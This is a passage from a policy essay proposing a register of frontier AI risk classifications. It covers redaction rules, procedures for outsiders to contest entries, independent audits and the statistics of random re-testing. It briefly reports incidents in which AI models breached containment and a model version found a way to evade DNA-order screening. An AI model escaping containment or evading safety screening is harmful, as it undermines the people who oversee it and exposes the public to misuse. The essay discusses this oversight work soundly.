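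The entry would have been less help with the second route to Critical, a novel attack on a hardened target by a model given only a general goal. VulnLMP mainly tests whether a model can find and exploit software flaws. On complete attacks, OpenAI's summary states only that Sol couldn't carry them out against hardened targets in testing. The July break-in seemed to contradict this. A list of what would change the classification would have obliged OpenAI to explain why the incident did or didn't count, but people would still have disagreed about whether the test environment was hardened. They also couldn't have attributed the whole attack to Sol, because Sol had worked with the stronger prototype.

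Nolan reports that Johnston also asked where the safeguards against misalignment were. Readers can't learn that from an entry about capability. The entry could list the safeguards a rating requires, but someone would have to inspect the company to find out whether they were in place.

OpenAI reaffirmed Sol's High rating on 7 August. In a register, that statement would have its own line in the history field, next to a space for reasons.

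### What publication could give away

Publishing some of this information could spoil tests or help attackers. If a company publishes its test questions, later models may learn the answers in training, which would make the test useless. A prompt that gets past a model's refusals is useful to an attacker as well as a tester. Irregular's tests of Sol turned up a flaw in a common mobile operating system that lets a malicious app read other apps' private data. Naming the system before its maker had fixed the flaw would have put its users at risk. A detailed description of how a company protects its model weights would help anyone trying to steal them.

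Trade secrets are a limited problem, because the eight fields don't cover how a company trained its model, which is what rivals would most like to know. The 2024 registry proposal would collect much more information about training, which is one reason to keep that kind of register confidential. Companies may be more reluctant to disclose their elicitation methods, since a good way of getting more out of a model is also commercially valuable. But a reader can judge the elicitation effort from the type of method, the number of attempts and the hours spent, without seeing the prompts.

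Developers can often publish a result without the dangerous part. The GPT-5.6 card discloses that a version of Sol identified a known but inconvenient way to evade a commercial system for screening DNA orders, but it doesn't describe the method. Readers learn what the model can do, but very little that would help them evade the screening.

The remaining details can go to people who need them, such as accredited reviewers, meaning outside experts who can check a test and keep what they see secure.

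| Material | Public | Accredited reviewer | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict, threshold, scores, cutoffs and history | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Test questions and answers | A harmless example | Everything in the reviewer's field | Everything |
| Elicitation | Types of method, attempts and hours | Full prompts and software | Full prompts and software |
| Unfixed flaws in other companies' products | Number and severity, with names after a fix | Details needed to check the result | Everything |
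| Protection of model weights | The standard the company claims to meet | Nothing, unless this is the reviewer's field | Everything |
| Training methods and data | Nothing | Only what affects a test | What it needs to check the entry |

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) notes that several developers already share many details of their tests with outside bodies such as national AI safety institutes. But sharing is usually voluntary. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give Britain's institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release.

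STREAM offers a good way to connect the public and private versions. When a developer leaves out sensitive material, an independent body sees it and adds a statement to the published report. The statement should be specific. "We read all 60 questions and agree that the cutoff is reasonable" is much more useful than "we reviewed the assessment".

### Who checks a redaction?

Under California's SB 53, a developer that redacts a report to protect trade secrets or security must give its reasons and keep the full text, but it decides for itself which redactions are necessary. Nobody else has to approve them or read the redacted text.

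Suppose a company removes all its biology scores and writes that they could help terrorists. A reader can't tell whether that is the real reason or whether the company removed the scores because they were embarrassing. The attorney general might obtain the full text in an investigation, but would first need a reason to start one.

A register could keep California's grounds for redaction and add a few conditions. A company shouldn't be able to redact the verdict, the threshold's wording, the dates, or whether a score passed its cutoff, because others couldn't contest the entry without them. It should send anything else it redacts to the regulator or a reviewer, who would state publicly whether the redacted material supports the verdict. Some redactions should also expire. For example, there is much less reason to hide which product had a flaw once the software company has fixed it.

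### The chemical plants' worst-case scenarios

The United States faced a harder version of this problem in 1999, when plants that held large amounts of dangerous chemicals had to send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a plan by June. Each plan included a worst-case scenario estimating how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people lived within that distance. EPA had intended to publish the plans online, but the FBI and other security officials objected that terrorists could search a national database for the deadliest targets.

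In August 1999 Congress passed a law that kept the scenarios off the internet and exempted them from ordinary freedom-of-information requests. Rules issued the next year put paper copies in federal reading rooms. Visitors had to show identification and could take notes but not make photocopies. They could look up to ten plants a month anywhere in the country, plus any that threatened the area where they lived or worked.

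About 15,000 plants had filed plans, so one person reading ten a month would have needed 125 years to read them all. That made it hard to compile a list of targets, but also prevented useful comparisons. A journalist couldn't rank the plants in a state by the number of people at risk, and an engineer couldn't easily check whether waterworks that had stopped using chlorine gas had smaller danger zones than those that hadn't. Neighbours could still see the scenarios that affected them most, if they could get to a reading room. The law also required EPA to give qualified researchers access if they agreed not to share the data, similar to the reviewer's access in the table above.

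Nobody can tell whether the restrictions prevented an attack, but they were easier to justify than a similar rule for AI verdicts would be. A terrorist choosing a target would want to know how many people a toxic cloud could reach, and the neighbours need the same information, so EPA couldn't give it to one group and keep it from the other. A model's score on a virology test would do little for an attacker except hint at which model to try. That hint matters more for open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. But anyone can test those models anyway, so hiding the score would mostly disadvantage people who don't have a laboratory.

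The reading rooms also show that even harmless information loses much of its value if people can't search and compare it. The public part of an AI register should therefore be a database that anyone can download, with the sensitive details kept elsewhere.

### Boilerplate and small developers

Companies may fill their entries with standard phrases. They could, for example, state in every entry that "extensive testing by qualified experts" found no cause for concern. The best protection is to ask for facts that are hard to write vaguely, such as the number of attempts, the cutoff and the date of the decision. Standard phrases are easier to use when giving reasons, but readers can compare the reasons with those in the company's previous entry. They should question an explanation that hasn't changed when the scores have doubled.

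STREAM's scoring system would also help, because outsiders could grade an entry and publish the result. McCaslin and colleagues note that the standard measures the quality of the reporting, not of the test, so a company could get full marks for a clear account of a bad test. Even that would help critics, who could at least see what was wrong with the test.

Cost is a more serious objection for small developers. OpenAI can fill in most of the fields from a system card it already publishes, while a company with 30 employees may have no biologist. However, if the register used the same thresholds as the American state laws, the main duties would fall only on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template, and McKernon and colleagues would let a developer keep full details for only the most capable models in a family. This is reasonable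 when a smaller model clearly can't do more than its larger relative. OpenAI reasoned this way when it applied its finding that Sol did not reach the Critical level to the two weaker GPT-5.6 models. In such cases, the entry should name the model the company tested and give the evidence that the others are weaker.

A small developer could use a similar shortcut by comparing its model with another company's. STREAM lets developers of less advanced models compare their scores with those of a stronger model instead of recruiting human experts. If a well-tested model is below a threshold and the new one does clearly worse on the same tests, a short entry should be enough. But leading models become more capable every year, so the models weaker than them gradually come to include some that can do real harm. The shortcut should therefore be available only when the stronger model has a current entry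 that puts it below the same threshold.

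## Who could contest an entry, and who would decide?

Publishing a developer's classification in a register would not by itself give outsiders a way to contest it. A virologist might see in the register that a developer had set the cutoff on a biology test at 54%, think this was too high, and email the company, but the company could ignore the email.

To contest the entry, the virologist needs a right to object and needs to know how much to prove. A reviewing body must answer by a deadline, and someone independent may need access to the model. The procedure also needs a rule for what the company may do in the meantime, and a remedy if the virologist is right. Three existing procedures have some of these elements, but none lets an outsider challenge a classification and be sure of an answer.

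### The EU's scientific panel

The EU's AI Act provides for a panel of up to 60 independent experts, most of whom work in academia, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. According to the Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a general-purpose model poses a concrete risk at EU level or meets the legal conditions for systemic risk. The Commission may then use its enforcement powers, and an alert about a concrete risk can also lead it to designate the model under Article 52.

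An alert needs the support of a majority of the panel, or 31 members when all 60 seats are filled. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025) explains that a majority is required because an alert can have serious implications for a developer. A third of the members can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse the request, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026).

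Outsiders can't start this process. The virologist could write to a panel member, who would then have to persuade 30 colleagues. Even if that worked, Article 90 wouldn't oblige the Commission to act or reply. The panel would also have to argue that the high cutoff creates a concrete risk, because a mistake under a company's own framework isn't a ground for an alert.

The European Commission's complaint channels wouldn't help the virologist either. Its *AI Act complaints tool* is open to the public but excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model developers. A separate form covers those duties, but the Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) limits it to companies that build products on someone else's model. A firm that sells laboratory software built on the model could use the form, and the Commission promises to examine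 its complaint but gives no deadline.

The panel has had some influence without issuing a public alert. It contributed questions when the AI Office requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents in which the companies lost control of models, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* (November 2026). The AI Office asked about every case in which a model had breached containment and how the companies had changed their risk assessments since.

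### Counting Zalando's customers

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to publish their average monthly number of users in the EU at least every six months. The Commission designates platforms with 45 million or more users as "very large", which brings extra duties. A platform can challenge its designation in court.

Zalando, an online fashion shop, challenged its April 2023 designation by the Commission. Only people who had seen products from outside sellers counted as users. Zalando estimated that there were about 30 million of them, based on the value of those sellers' sales, while the Commission counted everyone who used the site, more than 83 million people. Zalando couldn't tell which of them had seen outside sellers' products, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal against the designation* (2025). For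 example, some products had a single page regardless of who sold them, and customers learned the seller's name only after choosing a size. The court ruled that the Commission could therefore count everyone who used the site.

The court held the missing evidence against Zalando, the only party that could have collected it, without finding that 83 million people had seen outside sellers' products. MLex's *Zalando to challenge EU court ruling upholding VLOP status under DSA* (2025) reports that the company said it would appeal and complained that the method for counting users was still uncertain. That complaint is fair, and developers would have stronger grounds for a similar complaint about vague capability thresholds.

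Outsiders can check a published count against other evidence and send what they find to the Commission, which may use any information it has. But they have no right to a decision. The court's review mainly protects companies that object to a stricter classification. A consumer group that thought a platform had undercounted its users would struggle to bring a case for a stricter one.

### Asking the ministry in South Korea

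South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts extra duties on "high-impact" AI, such as systems that judge loan applications or control transport. The company decides whether its system qualifies. A company that is unsure can ask the Ministry of Science and ICT to confirm. Draft rules from November 2025 gave the ministry 30 days to reply, according to Asia Business Daily. Under the drafts, expert committees may advise, but courts would settle any dispute, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*.

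This helps an honest company that wants certainty before it launches a product. But asking is optional, and a company with a doubtful claim to exemption has the least reason to ask.

Only the company can request confirmation, but outsiders can contest a classification indirectly. The ministry can investigate complaints that a company has broken its safety duties for high-impact AI or for the most powerful models, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. If a rejected borrower complained that a lender had ignored the high-impact duties, the ministry would first have to decide whether the lender's system was high-impact. This route is mostly closed for now because the ministry is generally deferring investigations and fines for at least a year, except in cases of serious harm, according to the International Trade Administration.

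| | EU scientific panel | Digital Services Act | Korean confirmation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Does a model pose a systemic risk? | Does a platform have 45 million users? | Is a system's use high-impact? |
| Who can start the process | A majority of the panel | The Commission | The company |
| What an outsider can do | Try to persuade panel members | Send evidence to the Commission | Complain that the company broke a related duty |
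| Deadline for an answer | None | None for outsiders | 30 days for the company, in the draft rules |
| Who decides | The Commission | The Commission, then the EU's courts | The ministry, then the courts |

### Who may object, and what must they prove?

A register could accept objections from anyone, including the watchdog groups that disputed OpenAI's ratings in 2026, but someone would have to read them all. Accepting objections only from officials or accredited laboratories would greatly reduce the reading, but would leave those groups dependent on the company's goodwill again.

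It is probably better to filter objections by their content than by who files them. Anyone could file one if it names a field of the entry and gives a reason to doubt it. For example, "The cutoff rests on 19 scientists, and here is why they were unusually skilled" would qualify, but "This model is dangerous" would not. Employees should be able to file anonymously, since they may know the most and face the greatest risk if they object.

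The standard of proof matters even more, because almost no challenge would succeed if the virologist had to prove that the model was above the threshold. The developer has the model and the records. A fairer test would have two steps. The virologist would first have to show a good reason for doubt, much as Article 80 requires "sufficient reason" before an authority re-examines an exempt system. The developer would then have to show that its classification was reasonable.

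Zalando's case partly supports putting the second burden on the company. Zalando could have designed its website to count the right people, but a developer can't prove that nobody will ever get more capability out of its model. The developer should instead have to show that it ran suitable tests with serious effort and interpreted them sensibly. If it can't, the entry should change to "cannot rule out".

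Different objections also need different evidence. A critic who disputes OpenAI's reading of "all severity levels" needs only the text and an argument. A critic who says the developer put too little effort into its tests should describe a better method, and preferably report a higher score with it. The procedure should also accept doubts about the tests from people who agree with the verdict, as Zvi Mowshowitz does.

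### Who answers, and how quickly?

The developer should reply first, because it can correct a simple mistake within days. If the virologist isn't satisfied, someone else must decide. A regulator can demand documents and enforce its decision, though it may lack specialists and face political pressure. A panel of experts would understand the tests better, but many qualified people have worked with the developers. Courts are the most independent but by far the slowest. Zalando, for example, waited more than two years for its judgment.

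That would be far too slow for AI. OpenAI published its system card for GPT-5.6 Sol on 9 July 2026 and gave Astra a higher rating less than eight weeks later. The developer might reasonably have 14 days to reply and the regulator another 30 to decide, with advice from a small group of experts. Thirty days is short, but OpenAI took only 25 to move from "cannot rule out" to a firm rating for Astra. If the dispute required new tests, the regulator could take longer but would have to publish a date. Courts could review whether the regulator had acted lawfully.

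The parties will ignore deadlines unless missing one has a consequence. If the developer doesn't reply, the register could mark the verdict as "unsupported". If the regulator is late, it should have to publish the reason and a new date. Changing the verdict automatically would punish the developer for the regulator's delay.

### Access that a company can refuse

Some disputes can't be settled without new tests. An outside laboratory may need a version of the model that rarely refuses requests, which increases the risk of theft or misuse. The developer might therefore insist that testers work at the developer's own site. This protects the model but lets the developer watch the testers and perhaps control their tools.

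Much of this access is still voluntary. Anthropic did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before its release, though Martino Lena notes that the company's chief executive committed within days to embedding third-party evaluators there. Both decisions may have been made in good faith, but a challenger can't rely on access that a company can grant or refuse as it chooses, and a company has the most reason to refuse when it expects a bad result.

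The European Commission can now compel access, at least to models that fall under the AI Act. Martino Lena also mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside developers' offices, and the Commission's *Call for participants* seeks experts' advice on "embedded evaluations". Permanent teams would learn their developer's systems and could start a re-test quickly, but they might come to share the developer's outlook, so the Commission would have to rotate them.

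The simplest rule for a register is that the regulator chooses the tester and the developer must provide the version named in the entry. The virologist wouldn't personally need access to the model. This would keep a powerful model away from people who might misuse it and prevent rivals from using a challenge to inspect a competitor's product.

### What happens in the meantime?

If the developer's verdict stands until the regulator decides, a dangerous model may have weak safeguards for six weeks. If every challenge triggers the full safeguards, anyone can delay a launch just by filing one. Suppose a pause costs the developer $1 million a day. A challenge that took 44 days to fail would cost it $44 million, so a rival might file one against every launch.

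A compromise is to let the verdict stand until the regulator finds good reason to doubt it, which it could do within a week. The developer would then have to add quick, reversible safeguards, such as closer monitoring and tighter protection of the model's weights. OpenAI took such steps when it couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical. The developer could keep selling the model unless the evidence pointed to an urgent danger.

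Publishing the weights is different because nobody can take them back. A developer that plans to publish them should register its classification some weeks beforehand, and a credible challenge should delay publication until the regulator decides. This is a heavy burden on open-weight developers, so the regulator should deal with their cases first.

### What can the decision change?

The smallest remedy is a better explanation, such as a statement of how OpenAI interprets "all severity levels". The regulator should also be able to order a re-test, replace the classification and require the safeguards that go with the new classification.

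Replacing the verdict is the most intrusive of these powers, because the company set the threshold. A regulator that reads "many" more strictly than the company did is partly writing the company's policy. It could avoid this by asking whether the company's reading was reasonable when the company made the entry, and applying any stricter reading only to later models. But if the tests show that the model crosses the threshold even on the company's reading, the regulator should change the verdict at once.

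Fines should punish conduct such as hiding a test result. If they also punished honest mistakes, careful developers would fight every correction. The entry's history should record the old verdict, the challenge and the decision.

### What happened when auditors stopped working for the polluter

Challenges will miss mistakes that nobody outside the developer suspects. Regular independent checks could find some of these mistakes, but their value depends on who hires the checker.

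The Indian state of Gujarat requires heavily polluting factories to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year experiment with 473 factories. Half kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, nearly twice the going rate. Engineers from independent colleges repeated 20% of the readings without warning. In the second year, the most accurate auditors also earned more.

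Under the old system, audits were close to worthless. Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for smoke particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. The usual price of an audit didn't cover the cost of taking measurements, so some auditors probably took none.

The new arrangement changed both the reports and the pollution:

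| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |
| Pollution reported by auditors | Baseline | 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations higher |
| Actual pollution | Baseline | 0.21 standard deviations lower |

Reported pollution rose while actual pollution fell, as one would expect if auditors became more honest and factories reacted. The dirtiest factories cut their emissions most. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so better recruitment can't explain the result.

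The researchers changed several things at once, so nobody can tell how much each change contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. For example, a factory can still bribe a randomly assigned auditor if no one repeats the measurements. The regulator also had a record of punishing violations, and had cut off water or power to about a tenth of the factories in the year before the experiment. Honest audits might have achieved less without that enforcement.

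Illinois will forbid payments that depend on an audit's result, but a developer there will still choose and pay its own auditor. Gujarat's experience suggests that developers should not choose or pay their auditors directly. Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI, because perhaps only a handful of laboratories can run a serious biology test, and they may want other work from the same developers. Two honest laboratories can also get different scores if one uses better prompts. Still, a regulator could choose the laboratory and pay it from a levy on developers. If eight re-tests a year cost $2 million each, a dozen developers would each pay about $1.3 million a year.

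### How sure can an auditor be?

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026) proposed a wider system. Auditors would use confidential information to verify developers' safety claims, and would examine security, internal use of models and decision-making as well as test scores. The proposal sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence a reader can place in each audit.

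The proposal equates AAL-1 with the best current practice and recommends it as a baseline for all frontier developers. At this level, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At AAL-2, the near-term goal for the leading companies, auditors see more confidential material, rely less on the company's word and look at the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, the highest level, auditors could rule out that the company had deceived them about anything important.

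These levels would be useful in a register entry. An AAL-1 auditor might confirm that the published scores match the records the company supplied, while an AAL-2 auditor would be more likely to notice that the company had left out a test. If an entry said only "independently audited", readers couldn't tell which level of audit the company had undergone.

Brundage and colleagues also want a body to oversee the auditors, rules to stop companies shopping for a lenient auditor, and findings that lapse when the system changes. They call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the company, the problem Gujarat tackled. Several of them work for organisations that assess AI models and might gain business from the proposal. The proposal may still be right, but their interest in it is a reason to have someone else check the auditors. An audit also can't replace a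 challenge, because the virologist can't make an auditor look at the 54% cutoff.

### Re-testing eight entries out of 40

A regulator can't repeat every test, but it can repeat a random sample. Suppose the register contains 40 negative verdicts, four of which are wrong, and the regulator re-tests eight of the 40.

To find the chance that it misses all four, imagine placing the wrong entries one at a time. The first avoids the eight re-tested entries with probability 32/40. If it does, 31 of the remaining 39 places are safe for the second, and so on:

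(32/40) × (31/39) × (30/38) × (29/37) ≈ 0.39

So if a re-test always exposed an error, the regulator would catch at least one wrong entry with probability 1 − 0.39, or about 61%. Real re-tests will miss some errors, because the second laboratory may also fail to bring out what the model can do. The next table shows the effect of these misses.

| Chance that a re-test exposes a wrong entry | Catches at least one with 8 re-tests | Catches at least one with 16 re-tests |
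|---|---|---|
| 100% | 61% | 88% |
| 80% | 51% | 80% |
| 50% | 35% | 60% |

If tests expose only half of the errors, the regulator needs 16 tests to do about as well as it would with eight perfect ones, so it may be worth spending more on each test.

Re-tests can also raise false alarms. On average, 7.2 of the eight entries are correct. If a re-test wrongly contradicts a correct entry 5% of the time, the regulator can expect 0.36 false alarms. If re-tests expose half of the 0.8 incorrect entries, it can expect 0.4 correct alarms, so nearly half of all alarms would be false. A re-test that contradicts an entry should therefore start a review rather than change the verdict by itself.

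With eight random re-tests, a developer that gives a false verdict has a 20% chance of being exposed if the tests are perfect, and a 10% chance if they expose half the errors. To deter the hypothetical developer that saves $50 million by understating a capability, the fine and commercial loss would have to total $250 million in the first case and $500 million in the second. Random re-tests alone are therefore a modest deterrent, though whistleblowers and outside critics add to it.

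The regulator can improve its chance of catching an error by focusing on doubtful entries. If three of the four wrong entries were among the 20 with scores closest to their cutoffs, eight perfect re-tests within that group would have an 81% chance of catching at least one. But a developer that expected this could report a score far from the cutoff, so the regulator should still re-test some of the other entries.

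### Rivals and time-wasters

Companies will worry that activists or competitors will overwhelm them with objections. The content filter should remove most of the worthless ones. The regulator could combine those that make the same point and refuse to reopen a decided issue without new evidence. A fee would also discourage frivolous objections, but it would deter a university researcher much more than a rival with billions in revenue. It would be better to bar people for a year if they repeatedly file false claims.

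Rivals are among the best-qualified critics, but they have a conflict of interest. OpenAI's staff, for example, know how to get the most out of a model and would have a commercial reason to find mistakes in Anthropic's entries. The regulator should judge rivals' evidence like anyone else's, but make them declare their interest and hand over their full method. It could also require a rival to run the same test on its own models and register the scores, so that any stricter cutoff it wanted for a competitor would apply to it too.

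Letting sales continue while a challenge is pending does the most to discourage abuse, since a rival then has little to gain from a baseless challenge. Publicity could still hurt a company, so the register might show an objection only after it passes the initial filter. Developers may also avoid challenging one another for fear of retaliation, which is another reason not to depend on rivals alone.

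### Can regulators judge the answers?

The strongest practical objection is that the deciding body may know less than either side. Before its enforcement powers took effect, the EU's AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of whom worked on AI safety (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). A few of them might be able to judge a virology test, but they probably couldn't handle several disputes at once.

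Regulators can draw on outside experts. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission has hired outside specialists, including METR, to help its regulators spot signs that models might evade human oversight. The Commission is also developing a way to score outside evaluators on their skills and their independence from developers, according to its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Such scoring matters because the pool of experts is small. Miles Brundage, Yoshua Bengio and several others who contributed to *Frontier AI Auditing* also sit on the EU's scientific panel. A regulator that excluded everyone connected to the industry might have nobody left, so it should publish experts' interests and keep experts off cases involving their own clients or employers.

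Many disputes also take less expertise to settle than they seem to. An official doesn't need a biology degree to see that an entry leaves out the number of attempts, or that a company has read the same word in two ways. The February dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex was mainly about how to read a table. To decide the virologist's objection, the official could ask three laboratory scientists whether 54% is a sensible cutoff and publish their answers with the decision.
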